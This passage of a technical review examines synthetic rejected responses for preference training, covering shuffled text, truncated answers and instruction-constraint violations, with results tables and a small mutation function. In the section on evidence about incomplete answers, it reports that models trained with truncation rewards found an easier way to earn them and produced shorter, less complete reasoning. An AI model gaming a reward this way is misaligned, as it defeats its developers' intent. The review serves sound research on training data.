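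Ye and colleagues made a more relevant comparison. They sorted the errors in their edited code and in the untrained model's own programs by type, and report substantial overlap. This is encouraging for edits by DeepSeek-R1, but the result doesn't extend to edits made by fixed rules. Work on bug detectors also suggests that resemblance to real bugs can matter more than quantity. *RXSynth* (2026) cites a study in which synthetic bugs selected for their similarity to real ones worked better than a larger, unfiltered set. A dataset builder could do the same for preference training by counting the types of error in a model's failed programs and choosing mutation operators in those proportions, as the Prolog tool does for students.

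## Experiments with shuffled and truncated text

Shuffling and truncation leave each remaining sentence unchanged. For about twenty years, researchers have trained models to detect shuffled text, and their results give a good idea of what models learn from this training. Researchers have studied truncated answers much less, so most of what we know about them follows from the DPO formula.

### Cues in a shuffled text

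Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced the basic design in the 2000s. A program shuffles the sentences of a news article, and a model has to score the original above the shuffled copy. In preference training terms, the original is the chosen response and the copy is the rejected one, although there is no prompt. Their model, the *entity grid*, recorded which people and things each sentence mentioned and in what grammatical role. It scored a text by how those roles changed from one sentence to the next.

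A short text shows what a model could learn from such pairs:

1. Priya planted tomatoes along the north wall of her house.
2. She watered them every day.
3. However, the plants hardly grew.
4. The wall kept them in shade until evening.

These sentences have 23 other possible orders.

| Order | Number of orders | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Any that starts with 2, 3 or 4 | 18 | The text opens with "However", or with a pronoun that has nothing to refer to |
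| 1, 2, 4, 3 and 1, 4, 3, 2 | 2 | "However" follows a reason to expect poor growth |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2 | The watering no longer leads up to the disappointment |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1 | Nothing, because this order reads as well as the original |

A model would pick the original in 89% of pairs if it checked only the opening sentence and guessed whenever that sentence had not moved. To reject "The wall kept them in shade until evening. However, the plants hardly grew", a model would have to know that tomatoes need sun. The order in the last row resembles an equivalent mutant in mutation testing, since the rule changed the text without making it worse.

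The shortcut of checking only the first sentence works more often on longer texts. A random shuffle of a 20-sentence article moves the first sentence 95% of the time, so a model may only need to recognise a typical opening to tell the original from the shuffled version.

Shuffling has an advantage over most other rules because it preserves a text's words and length, so neither can be used to tell the original from the shuffled version. A uniform shuffle also makes every order equally likely, so opening with "However" suggests that a text was shuffled only because real writing rarely opens that way.

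### The Shuffle Test

By 2021 this task, now known as the Shuffle Test, was nearly solved. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a standard language model of the time, on shuffled Wall Street Journal articles. Training took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor. The model picked the original in 97.8% of test pairs, compared with about 93% for the previous best.

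They doubted that this made the model a good judge of coherence. They thought it had most likely learned to recognise features specific to shuffled text, or "shuffled-ness", and proposed testing models without training them on shuffled text. A generative model such as GPT-2 computes the probability of the original and shuffled texts, and the less probable one is classified as shuffled. GPT-2 medium scored 91.2% this way on the Wall Street Journal articles, so ordinary language modelling already teaches most of what the test measures.

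They then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of consecutive sentences instead of single ones. They had cut documents to 20 sentences, so shuffling single sentences could break all 19 transitions between sentences, while shuffling blocks of five could break only three.

| Sentences per block | People, news | GPT-2 medium, news | GPT-2 medium, legal texts | GPT-2 medium, Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
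| 1 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

People did almost as well with large blocks as with small ones, although they needed about 40% more time. On the Reddit stories, GPT-2's performance fell nearly to chance. The people tested were Laban and colleagues and one hired proofreader, so the human results describe careful readers. Anyone who makes rejected responses by shuffling could also shuffle blocks, to remove most of the local cues while leaving a fault that people still notice.

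### From shuffled text to real incoherence

A model that detects shuffled articles may still be poor at judging unshuffled texts. In *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020) trained five coherence models on shuffled news and had them compare human translations of news with machine translations. In a separate study, people clearly found the human translations more coherent.

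| Model | Original above shuffled copy | Human above machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6% | 51.8% |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4% | 54.8% |
| Neural entity grid with word meanings | 88.5% | 49.3% |
| Transferable model | 91.8% | 48.7% |
| Unified model | 93.2% | 43.4% |

The model that was best at detecting shuffled text did worst on translations. It preferred the machine translation to the human one more often than not, so its accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. It also agreed least with people about which of two extracted summaries was more coherent.

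The comparison is a little unfair to shuffling because machine translations normally keep sentences in their original order. Their faults lie mostly inside sentences, which shuffling leaves unchanged. One candidate in the human study said that protesters "have taken deadly weapons coup", and a model trained only on sentence order is not trained to penalize that kind of error. When Mohiuddin and colleagues retrained the models on translation data, their judgements of translations improved, which suggests that the problem lay more in the rejected texts than in the models.

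Three of the same researchers, Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin, later got much better results from shuffled text in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (2021). They trained XLNet, a large pretrained language model, on shuffled news in three ways. The first version compared each article with one shuffled copy at a time, and the second with five. The third drew 50 shuffled copies and trained on the five that the current model scored highest, which are the hardest for it to reject. Using the hardest examples made training unstable, so the researchers added a second, slowly changing version of the network to stabilize it.

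| Model | Shuffled news | Summaries rated by people | Intruding sentence, CNN | Intruding sentence, Wikipedia | Right or wrong story ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified model | 94.1% | 46.3% | 67.2% | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| XLNet, one copy | 98.2% | 64.8% | 92.0% | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| XLNet, five copies | 98.6% | 66.9% | 92.8% | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| XLNet, hardest copies | 98.6% | 67.2% | 93.4% | 72.0% | 74.6% |

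Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning a better pretrained model. On the summaries, that change added 18.5 points, while using more and harder corrupted copies added another 2.4. On a fifth test, which used stories written by language models, agreement with human judges barely rose, from 0.46 for the older model to 0.47 for the best new one. Agreement among the judges was 0.84.

Jwalapuram and colleagues also tested the final model on texts with a few words changed by hand, where chance accuracy is 50%. The model always detected a wrong pronoun, such as "it" for a woman, and detected a wrong tense 96% of the time. It did less well when "and" was changed to "but" (78%), when an added "not" contradicted the rest of the text (78%) or when a sportsman was said to have 6.7 wins (80%). This matches the tomato example, where a misplaced pronoun is obvious but spotting a misplaced "However"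 takes some understanding. XLNet's pretraining probably contributed to these scores too, so they don't show exactly what the model learned from the shuffled copies.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CoUDA*, argued that coherence depends on both how a text is organised as a whole and how each sentence leads to the next, and that the incoherent texts used in training should cover both. They shuffled sentences to disrupt the organisation. To disrupt the links between sentences, they removed a sentence from the middle of a text and had a model write a replacement after seeing only the text before the gap or only the text after it. The replacement fits the text the model saw but often clashes with the text on the other side. They tested the resulting coherence models by correlating their scores with human ratings of summaries.

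| Incoherent texts used in training | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 56.3 |
| Sentence swapped in from another text by rule | 53.8 |
| Sentence rewritten by a model | 57.6 |
| Shuffled and swapped by rule | 56.6 |
| Shuffled and rewritten by a model | 60.0 |

Adding foreign sentences to the shuffled texts by rule hardly helped, while adding rewritten sentences raised the correlation by 3.7 points. Zhu and colleagues think the foreign sentences are too easy to spot because they often have little to do with the text around them.

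When the rewriting model saw the text on both sides of the gap, its replacement often fitted well, but the training data still labelled the result as incoherent. Training on such examples alone gave a correlation of 30.2. Showing the rewriting model the text on only one side raised the correlation to 53.7, so correct labels mattered far more than the choice between shuffling and rewriting.

### Training writers with shuffled text

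The models described so far only score text. *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used such models to train a generator that is given the first five sentences of a hotel review and writes the next five. One model scored how well the whole continuation fitted the opening, and another scored each pair of neighbouring sentences. Reinforcement learning then trained the generator to write text that scored well.

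On 200 samples, people found the trained generator's text more coherent than the original generator's in 37.2% of judgements and less coherent in 31.8%, with the rest undecided. The average length of the generated continuations fell from 1.08 to 1.02 times that of the real ones after training.

Shuffling probably contributed little to the results. For a training batch of $B$ reviews, the first judge compared each real continuation with $2B-1$ bad ones. Only one of these was the real continuation with its sentences shuffled. Another $B-1$ were unaltered continuations from other reviews, and the remaining $B-1$ were shuffled continuations from other reviews. A judge could reject nearly all of the bad continuations by noticing that they described another hotel. Cho, Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without the shuffled continuations.

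Son, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Write with Coherence from Negative Examples*, trained a model to continue short stories and how-to texts. Their loss pulled the internal representation of the model's continuation towards the correct ending and away from a wrong one. People wrote some of the wrong endings, and others came from random stories. In a survey of 107 people, readers preferred the result to text from a model trained only on correct endings and to text from a model trained to avoid repetition. These comparisons support the use of wrong endings, but they don't test the effect of sentence order.

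A third project shows how closely a generator can follow a shuffling rule. In *Enhancing Coherence of Extractive Summarization with Multitask Learning*, Jie, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained a program that summarises an article by selecting sentences from it. They also trained a judge on shuffled articles, where a sentence counted as coherent if it still followed its original neighbour. Trained against this judge, the summariser selected more sentences that were adjacent in the article. Jie and colleagues used the share of adjacent sentences as their automatic measure of coherence, so the measure largely repeats the training signal. Copying any three consecutive sentences would earn a perfect score. Their human evaluation also found better coherence and is more informative.

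### Shuffled answers and current models

A limited search found no experiment that used shuffled answers as rejected responses in DPO, or to train a reward model for a current language model. The coherence models are similar, since XLNet was trained on the same kind of pairs, with a loss that depends on the difference between two scores. *Structured Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Long-Horizon Task Planning* (2025) describes preference training on the coherence of reasoning, but some of its rejected responses are less coherent chains written by the model itself that lead to the same action.

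The formula suggests two problems with using shuffled answers in DPO. One is that the model probably already prefers the original in most pairs, as GPT-2 did. Every pair still starts with a loss of $\log 2$, so much of the training would go into widening gaps that were already wide enough.

The other problem is that DPO can penalize a sentence that isn't at fault. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the first two tomato sentences match the original, so their terms cancel in the DPO loss. DPO then makes "The wall kept them in shade until evening" less likely straight after the watering. But that sentence makes sense there, and the text goes wrong only when "However" follows it. A reward model avoids this problem because it scores the finished text.

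Recent work also raises doubts about whether shuffling harms reasoning. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that language models could extract the final answer from a chain of reasoning almost as often when its lines were shuffled as when they were in order. The models were not simply solving the problems again, because without any chain, two large models, OLMo-3.1-32B and DeepSeek-V3.1-671B, solved none of the problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A shuffled solution is harder for people to read, but training on it as a rejected response may teach the model style more than correctness.

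Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found a use for shuffled reasoning that does not involve rejected responses. They wanted models to rely on their written reasoning instead of deciding on an answer first and justifying it afterwards. During reinforcement learning, a model wrote a chain of steps $s$ and a final answer. A program then made $M=2$ shuffled copies $\tilde s^{(1)},\tilde s^{(2)}$, and a frozen copy of the starting model computed

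$$F=\ell(s)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde s^{(j)})$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer, given the question and the chain. A high $F$ means the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. Among the correct responses to a question, those with a higher $F$ received a larger reward.

After training on two types of puzzle, Gemma-3-4B solved 46.8% of 500 puzzles of other types, compared with 41.8% when it was trained with a reward for correct answers alone. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, and it shrinks to 1.6 percentage points (45.8% against 44.2%) in a second evaluation that sampled many attempts per puzzle. The model also reported more often that a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer (34.0% of cases against 18.8%), but it became more likely to go along with wrong suggestions and less likely to decline questions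 that have no answer.

This method uses the shuffled chain for measurement and never trains the model to avoid it. A model that can already detect shuffled text therefore gets no reward for doing so, which removes the shortcut that worried Laban's team.

### What DPO learns from a truncated answer

A truncated answer shares its whole text with the correct one, so it is possible to work out exactly what DPO learns from the pair. Write the chosen response as an opening $u$, an ending $v$ and a special token $e$ that marks the end of the response. The rejected response consists of $u$ followed directly by $e$. Let $\rho(a\mid b)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid b)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid b)$ be the log-ratio of a piece of text $a$ after context $b$. The two responses then have the log-ratios

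$$s_\theta(x,y_w)=\rho(u\mid x)+\rho(v\mid x,u)+\rho(e\mid x,u,v)$$

$$s_\theta(x,y_l)=\rho(u\mid x)+\rho(e\mid x,u)$$

and the difference that enters the DPO loss is

$$\rho(v\mid x,u)+\rho(e\mid x,u,v)-\rho(e\mid x,u)$$

The opening cancels completely, so a model learns nothing from the pair about how to begin an answer, and the loss doesn't stop the opening from becoming less likely. The first two terms reward the missing ending, and the last penalises stopping at the cut.

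In the Natalia problem, the correct answer might be "She sold 24 in May, so 72 altogether", and the rejected response the same text cut after "so". DPO makes " 72 altogether" more likely and stopping at "so" less likely. Right after "so", the correct answer has " 72" where the rejected one has the end token. A small training step acting directly on the model's scores at that position raises the score of " 72" and lowers that of the end token by the same amount, leaving all other words' scores unchanged.

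A model can reduce this loss in two ways that teach it little about completeness.

A model can learn to prefer a full answer over a truncated one just by making the end token less likely at the cut. Cho, Oh and colleagues described this weakness, and here lowering the probability of one token is enough. If the cut falls mid-sentence, this may hardly change what the model writes. For example, if the model stops after "so" once in a thousand times, never stopping there changes at most one in a thousand of the answers that reach this point. Cutting at the end of a sentence teaches the model something more useful. After "She sold 24 in May.", it might stop 30% of the time, so learning to go on would change many answers.

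The second way to lower the loss is to make the missing ending more likely without changing the probability of stopping at the cut. Suppose the ending has 50 tokens and each becomes 10% more probable. Their total log-ratio rises by $50\log 1.1$, or about 4.8. With $\beta=0.2$, this lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.33. The gain would come from imitating the ending, as in supervised fine-tuning. This fits the conclusion of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, while the choice of rejected responses is often less important.

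If the truncated response has no end token, the last term disappears:

$$\rho(v\mid x,u)+\rho(e\mid x,u,v)$$

DPO no longer directly lowers the probability of any text. It only trains the model to imitate the ending, with a weight that shrinks as the ending becomes more likely. The end token at the cut loses a little probability, but only because all the alternatives to the next word do.

A dataset builder has to check how the training program handles the end token, because programs that clip long responses to a maximum length may remove it without warning, even when the builder included it. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which describes a model that checks whether actions on a screen have succeeded, states that its DPO sums include the end token and that its pairs contain no truncated responses.

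Deleting a passage from the middle works differently. The text after the gap appears in both responses but follows different text in each, so it does not cancel, and the chosen response can lose probability, as described earlier for other edits with a long shared ending.

### The length confound

Because a truncated response is always shorter than the correct one, a model could learn to write more instead of learning to finish.

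Preference training can teach a model how long its responses should be. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a small language model, names length control as a typical success of DPO. Its developers wanted the model to follow length instructions. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025) describes selecting rejected responses by rules, such as favouring longer outputs, to help reduce repetition. Using truncated answers as the rejected responses would instead push the model towards longer responses.

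Several changes to the data could separate completeness from length:

- **A longer rejected response.** The chosen response could be a short complete solution, such as "Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 72." The rejected one could be the first part of a wordier solution: "In April, Natalia sold clips to 48 of her friends. In May she sold half as many as in April, and half of 48 is 24." The incomplete answer is now the longer one. But the responses no longer share an opening, so differences in style can enter the loss.
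- **Padding.** KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, tests judge models with truncated and shuffled answers, and also with answers that repeat some of their own sentences at the end. These are worse than the originals but longer. In training, they would balance the length cue, although a model might then learn to avoid repetition as a separate trick.
- **A foreign ending.** A rule could replace the missing ending with one of similar length from another problem. If every ending is right in one pair and wrong in another, neither its length nor its wording reveals the label. The continuations that Cho, Zhang and colleagues took from other reviews are built this way. A model would learn that the ending must fit the question, which is close to completeness but not the same.
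- **Both kinds of length error.** The errors that Corbeil and colleagues had GPT-4o write include both excessive brevity and excessive length, so a rejected answer is not always the shorter one.

Another way to make DPO less sensitive to length is to add a regularisation term to the loss. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a large language model called Ling, describes trying this, but ordinary DPO did better, especially on mathematics and code. Longer solutions in those subjects may contain more of the necessary reasoning, so a general penalty on length differences may also remove some useful signal.

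Jwalapuram and colleagues trained their model on shuffled and original texts with the same number of sentences, but the texts they wanted to judge later varied in length. They therefore taught the model to treat a random slice of a coherent article much like the whole article. A truncation rule would label the same slice as rejected. Whether shortening a text makes it worse depends on what the reader needed from it, and someone who asks a question usually needs the end of the answer.

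### Evidence on incomplete answers

The same limited search found no experiment that trained a model with DPO using truncated answers as the rejected responses, so nobody seems to have measured whether such training makes answers more complete or only longer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) cuts both responses in each pair to their first part, and the resulting DPO models still wrote full answers. Because both responses are cut, they no longer differ in length or completeness, so the experiment does not test the effect of truncating only the rejected response.

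The closest training result comes from Yu and colleagues, who compared their shuffling reward with two truncation rewards. The truncation rewards favoured reasoning that affected the final answer, as measured by cutting the reasoning short and checking how much the answer, or its probability, changed.

| Additional reward | Average length of reasoning | Chains that derive the answer explicitly | Accuracy on new puzzle types |
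|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 tokens | not given | 41.8% |
| Answer changes after truncation | 350 tokens | 27% | 34.2% |
| Answer less likely after truncation | 316 tokens | 30% | 34.2% |
| Answer less likely after shuffling | 1,762 tokens | 74% | 46.8% |

The truncation rewards made the reasoning shorter and less complete. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models had found an easier way to earn the rewards. When a chain contains little useful information, the answer is close to a guess, and a guess changes easily when any part of the chain is missing. DPO on truncated answers would not have this particular loophole, because it raises the probability of a fixed, complete ending, but the experiment shows that a truncation signal can teach a model behavior very different from what its designers wanted.

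Existing reward models give different scores when steps are missing. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed parts of mathematics solutions and measured how much the scores changed. Removing the last half of the steps often changed the scores more than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. They measured the size of each change but not its direction, so a large change doesn't necessarily mean the incomplete solution scored lower.

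Completeness is hard to measure. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of using a language model to judge notes from medical visits. The judges had to tell a damaged note from the intact version, where a score of 0.5 is chance. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when content was missing. Even the best judge scored no higher than about 0.53 if the note still mentioned the deleted fact elsewhere. By contrast, *LongEval* (2025) reports that the score a judge gave a long text for following instructions fell from 88% to 52% as more of its sections were replaced with ones that did not belong.

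A filter based on judge models, like the one Rakhmasari and colleagues used, would tend to discard answers with subtle omissions and keep those that end abruptly. A judge comparing the trained models might also reward the longer answer without noticing what was still missing. A safer method is to list in advance the facts or steps each answer needs, then count how many appear and compare answers of similar length.

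## Experiments with injected instruction violations

Many prompts set conditions that a short program can check, such as staying under a word limit, using a certain keyword, answering in French or returning valid JSON. IFEval, a widely used test, has 25 templates for such constraints, each with a small Python function that checks whether an answer complies. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) adds 29 more for training and another 58 for a harder test, IFBench. One IFBench constraint requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

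These checks test whether an answer follows its instructions, much as test suites check code. A program can break a constraint in a correct answer and then use them to confirm that the edited answer fails.

### Breaking exactly one constraint

A rejected response teaches a clearer lesson if it breaks one constraint and satisfies all the others. The following function tries to produce one:

```python
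def break_one(answer, constraints):
    if not all(c.holds(answer) for c in constraints):
        return None                 # start from a compliant answer
    target = random.choice(constraints)
    for edit in target.edits:       # edits that suit this constraint
        damaged = edit(answer)
        broken = [c for c in constraints if not c.holds(damaged)]
        if broken == [target]:      # all the others still hold
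            return damaged
    return None
```

Suppose a prompt asks how to make tea and requires the answer to be at most 25 words, all in lowercase, and include the word "kettle". A compliant answer with 23 words is "boil water in a kettle, pour it over a teabag, wait four minutes, then remove the bag and add milk if you like."

| Target | Edit | Constraints broken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
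| Word limit | Add "serve it hot." | Word limit | Keep |
| Keyword | Change "kettle" to "pan" | Keyword | Keep |
| Lowercase | Change "boil" to "Boil" | Lowercase | Keep |
| Word limit | Add "Serve it while it is still hot." | Word limit and lowercase | Discard |

The final check catches the capital letter in the last row. Language constraints are harder to break by rule because a program can detect French but needs a translation model or a stock sentence to write it. The constraints in a prompt must also be compatible, or no answer could satisfy them all. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) describes adding one to six constraints to a prompt and filtering out any that conflict with those already chosen.

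A brief, incomplete search found no training experiment in which a program made the edits, though some may exist. The closest match is *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instruction following for questions about videos. *VCIFBench* prompted a model to break one constraint in a correct answer and preserve the rest. Some of the model's edits were superficial and did not clearly break any constraint, so those were revised by hand. Most of the evidence in this section therefore concerns violations that models wrote.

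### Spotting the edit without the instruction

If the rejected response is always the edited one, a model may learn to recognise it without using the instruction. In the tea example, it could learn to avoid "serve it hot" or to prefer "kettle" to "pan". Both habits lower the loss on these pairs, but neither depends on what the user asked for, so the model might mention kettles even when they are irrelevant.

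Although some cues are easy to overlook, length is simple to balance. Mixing maximum and minimum word limits keeps the rejected responses from always being longer, or always shorter, than the chosen ones.

### Editing the instruction instead

Another approach keeps the answer unchanged and edits the instruction so that the answer no longer satisfies it. As in the swapped-roles arrangement described earlier, the label then can't be determined from the answer's text alone.

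In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) created instruction violations for long-form writing. They collected 20,000 human-written texts, mostly 2,000 to 5,000 words long. For each text, GPT-4-turbo wrote an instruction that could have produced it, with a main goal and about ten constraints. The same model, rather than a fixed rule, then made a small change to each constraint so that the text would violate it.

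Their training method, I-ORPO, adapts the ORPO loss to compare two instructions instead of two answers:

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x_w)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x_l)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x_w$ is the correct instruction, $x_l$ is the corrupted one, and $y$ is the text. $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary loss for imitating $y$, and $\lambda$ weights the comparison. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.4, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with one constraint per instruction, and compared the result with a version trained only to imitate the texts.

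| Measure | Before training | Imitation only | I-ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text more likely after the correct instruction (one constraint) | 62.5% | 81.2% | 98.4% |
| Text more likely after the correct instruction (all constraints, one corrupted) | 90.4% | 91.0% | 98.3% |
| Constraints satisfied in the model's own writing, judged by people | not reported | 67% | 68% |

I-ORPO made the model much better at telling the two instructions apart, but the model's own writing satisfied hardly any more constraints. The last row covers 321 constraints, so one percentage point is about three constraints. People still preferred I-ORPO's texts for coherence (72% of comparisons), informativeness (73%) and readability (67%).

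Editing the instruction can also move the artifact there. A model could then lower the loss by making any text less likely after a prompt that looks edited. GPT-4-turbo corrupted the test instructions the same way as the training instructions, so the high scores in the first two rows don't rule this out. Pham and colleagues list the effect of surface features, such as instruction length, as an open question.

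### Pairs that work in both directions

A *cross-paired* design uses two instructions with the same two answers, and the preferred answer switches with the instruction. In the tea example, the second instruction could ask for at least 26 words. The original 23-word answer would then be the rejected response, and the edited 26-word answer would be the chosen one.

Let $m_1$ be the reward gap in favour of A under instruction 1, and $m_2$ the gap in favour of B under instruction 2. A scorer that ignores the instruction must give $m_1=m$ and $m_2=-m$ for some number $m$. Its average loss over the two pairs is

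$$\tfrac12\left[\log(1+e^{-m})+\log(1+e^{m})\right]=\log\left(2\cosh\tfrac m2\right)\ge\log 2\approx 0.693$$

On cross-paired data, a model that ignores the instruction gets its lowest average loss, $\log 2$ (about 0.69), by having no preference between the two responses. If it favours A by 2, its loss is 0.13 when A is the chosen response and 2.13 when A is the rejected one, an average of 1.13. DPO also starts at $\log 2$. If the average loss on unseen cross-paired data falls below that, the model must be using the instruction.

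No answer must be able to satisfy both the original instruction and its replacement. *CompliBench* (2026), a test of models that look for rule violations in dialogues, gives the example of replacing "at most 3 options" with exactly two. An answer with two options obeys both rules, so it can't serve as a violation.

Cross-pairing has two other weaknesses. First, if instruction 2 and answer B are always the edited ones, a model could learn to match edited prompts with edited answers. Builders can prevent this by randomly choosing which instruction and which answer to edit. Second, the edited answer is the chosen response half the time, so if its padding is clumsy, the model would learn to write that way. Writing a new answer to instruction 2 avoids that problem but is less simple than applying a rule.

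Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested this design on reward models. GPT-4 Turbo wrote prompts, each with two answers and two contexts, so that switching the context reversed which answer was better. For instance, one of two essays about pineapple on pizza suits a nutrition project, and the other suits a business competition. Without the context, every model tested picked the right answer about half the time. On Preference Bench, an earlier dataset without such reversals, the judge model Prometheus-2 scored 95.0% without the stated criterion and 95.1% with it.

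After training on a mixture of reversed pairs and ordinary preference data, a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.5% when the context was a short criterion, and from 74.9% to 96.2% when it was a scenario. On a dataset from other researchers, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. But the model didn't always follow the context. When the context called for rating bad answers higher, the model's ratings matched people's ordinary preferences in 51.8% of conversations from Chatbot Arena. A model that always followed the context would have matched them in almost none.

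Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, used cross-paired data to train models that write answers. They gave Qwen2-72B an instruction and a compliant answer, and had it add, remove or revise constraints so that the answer no longer complied, then write a new answer. The same model scored the new answers, and only those with full marks stayed in the data. Removing a constraint can't by itself make a compliant answer fail, but a last check by the model may have filtered out such cases.

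The IOPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m_1+m_2)$. A fixed preference for A raises $m_1$ and lowers $m_2$ by the same amount, so it does not affect the loss. Anything that depends only on the instruction also cancels. Ordinary DPO on the same two pairs penalises a fixed preference.

The comparison below uses TRACE, a test with the same kinds of constraints as the training data, and IFEval, which comes from other researchers. Scores are the percentage of prompts for which the response satisfies every constraint.

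| Training | Qwen2-7B, TRACE | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.5 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 74.3 |
| DPO, worse answers written on request | 67.2 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| DPO, cross-paired answers | 67.1 | 56.7 | 69.0 | 77.9 |
| Same answer, two instructions | 66.7 | 55.1 | 69.6 | 77.3 |
| IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 70.7 | 78.2 |

Cross-pairing made no difference on TRACE. On IFEval, DPO with cross-paired answers beat DPO with deliberately worse answers by 4.0 points for Qwen2-7B (1.3 standard errors) and 6.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B (2.4 standard errors). Training on the worse answers lowered Llama's IFEval score. We would expect these results if one-way pairs teach habits that work only on familiar prompts. But the cross-paired runs also had two pairs for every original instruction, and their rejected responses were good answers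 to a different prompt, so the cross-pairing design may not explain the whole difference.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) criticises IOPO for needing two perfect answers. Its method samples an ordinary answer and reverses the constraints that answer failed, so that the answer complies with the new instruction.

### Violations that a model writes

*MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used both a random rule and the model being trained to make rejected responses. The model split an instruction into separate constraints, and a program dropped 30% of them at random, always keeping the first. The model then rewrote the shortened instruction and answered it. This answer became the rejected response to the full instruction, and the model's answer to the full instruction became the chosen one.

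With 2,000 instructions, LLaMA-3-8B's share of prompts with every constraint satisfied rose from 24% to 30% on CFBench, a test with 1,000 prompts. Qwen2-7B's share rose from 36% to 44%. The scores are a little unstable, since Huang and colleagues elsewhere report 34% for what seems to be the same LLaMA model.

Dropping constraints worked better than having the model negate them or replace them with unrelated ones. Dropping scored 34% with LLaMA and 43% with Qwen2, compared with 28% and 37% for negating and 28% and 39% for replacing. Huang and colleagues think less suitable changes lead to answers too far from the original. But in all their pairs the chosen response answers the more demanding instruction, so a model could learn to favour answers that look elaborate.

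In *D-CoT*, Ubukata (2026) had Qwen3-235B write both the chosen and rejected responses to a fixed specification. The chosen responses use separate tags for three stages of reasoning: establishing facts, calculating and exploring alternatives. Each rejected response follows one of 31 categories of failure. Some leave out all the tags, omit a necessary one or start exploring before establishing the facts. Others have flawed content or unsafe advice. A program could remove tags and check that they are missing, but it could not produce or check the unsafe advice.

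Training Qwen3-8B with ORPO on 5,079 pairs raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 55.7% to 64.7%. Its score on GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, rose from 43.0% to 52.8%. Much of the GPQA-diamond gain came from the model finishing its responses more often. The share of responses with no answer that the scoring program could extract fell from 30.9% to 4.2%. If each of those responses gets 25% credit, the expected score of a random guess, the gain shrinks from 9.8 points to 3.1.

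The model got its best MMLU-Pro score without a prompt asking for tags, so the benefit doesn't depend on requesting them. Ubukata did not test whether the model uses tags correctly when asked, and did not train versions with particular failure categories left out of the data. Most of the improvement may come from imitating the chosen responses.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

A model could learn to obey the constraints in its training data without getting better at following instructions in general. Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFBench to detect this, so none of its 58 test constraints appear in their training data.

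*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for a successor to IOPO and MuSC. A strong model, DeepSeek v3.1, changed one constraint at a time in an instruction. Some changes made the old and new instructions incompatible, while others let some answers satisfy both. DeepSeek then wrote answers to both instructions, and a separate Python function checked each constraint.

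The table shows strict accuracy after training on prompts with IFEval-style constraints. The rows from Pyatkin and colleagues use answers sampled from five models, and their training data also included 29 other constraints.

| Training | Familiar constraints (IFEval) | Unfamiliar constraints (IFBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, DPO on Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 90.7 | 26.5 → 32.0 |
| Li and colleagues, DPO on Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 → 88.0 | 22.5 → 36.4 |
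| Pyatkin and colleagues, DPO on a fine-tuned Tülu-3-8B | 72.8 → 76.9 | 20.7 → 25.2 |
| Pyatkin and colleagues, further DPO on Tülu-3-8B | 81.1 → 79.7 | 25.5 → 29.3 |

All four models improved on unfamiliar constraints, but only Llama's gain (3.7 standard errors) is clearly more than chance. Qwen2.5-7B improved far more on familiar constraints, while Llama improved more on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested on only 108 IFEval prompts, so their IFEval scores are rough.

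Another experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek's answers as the chosen responses and Qwen's own failures as the rejected ones. This version reached only 75.7% on IFEval and 24.8% on IFBench, possibly because a model can tell the responses in such pairs apart by style. In the new method, DeepSeek wrote both answers, and each could be right for one of the instructions.

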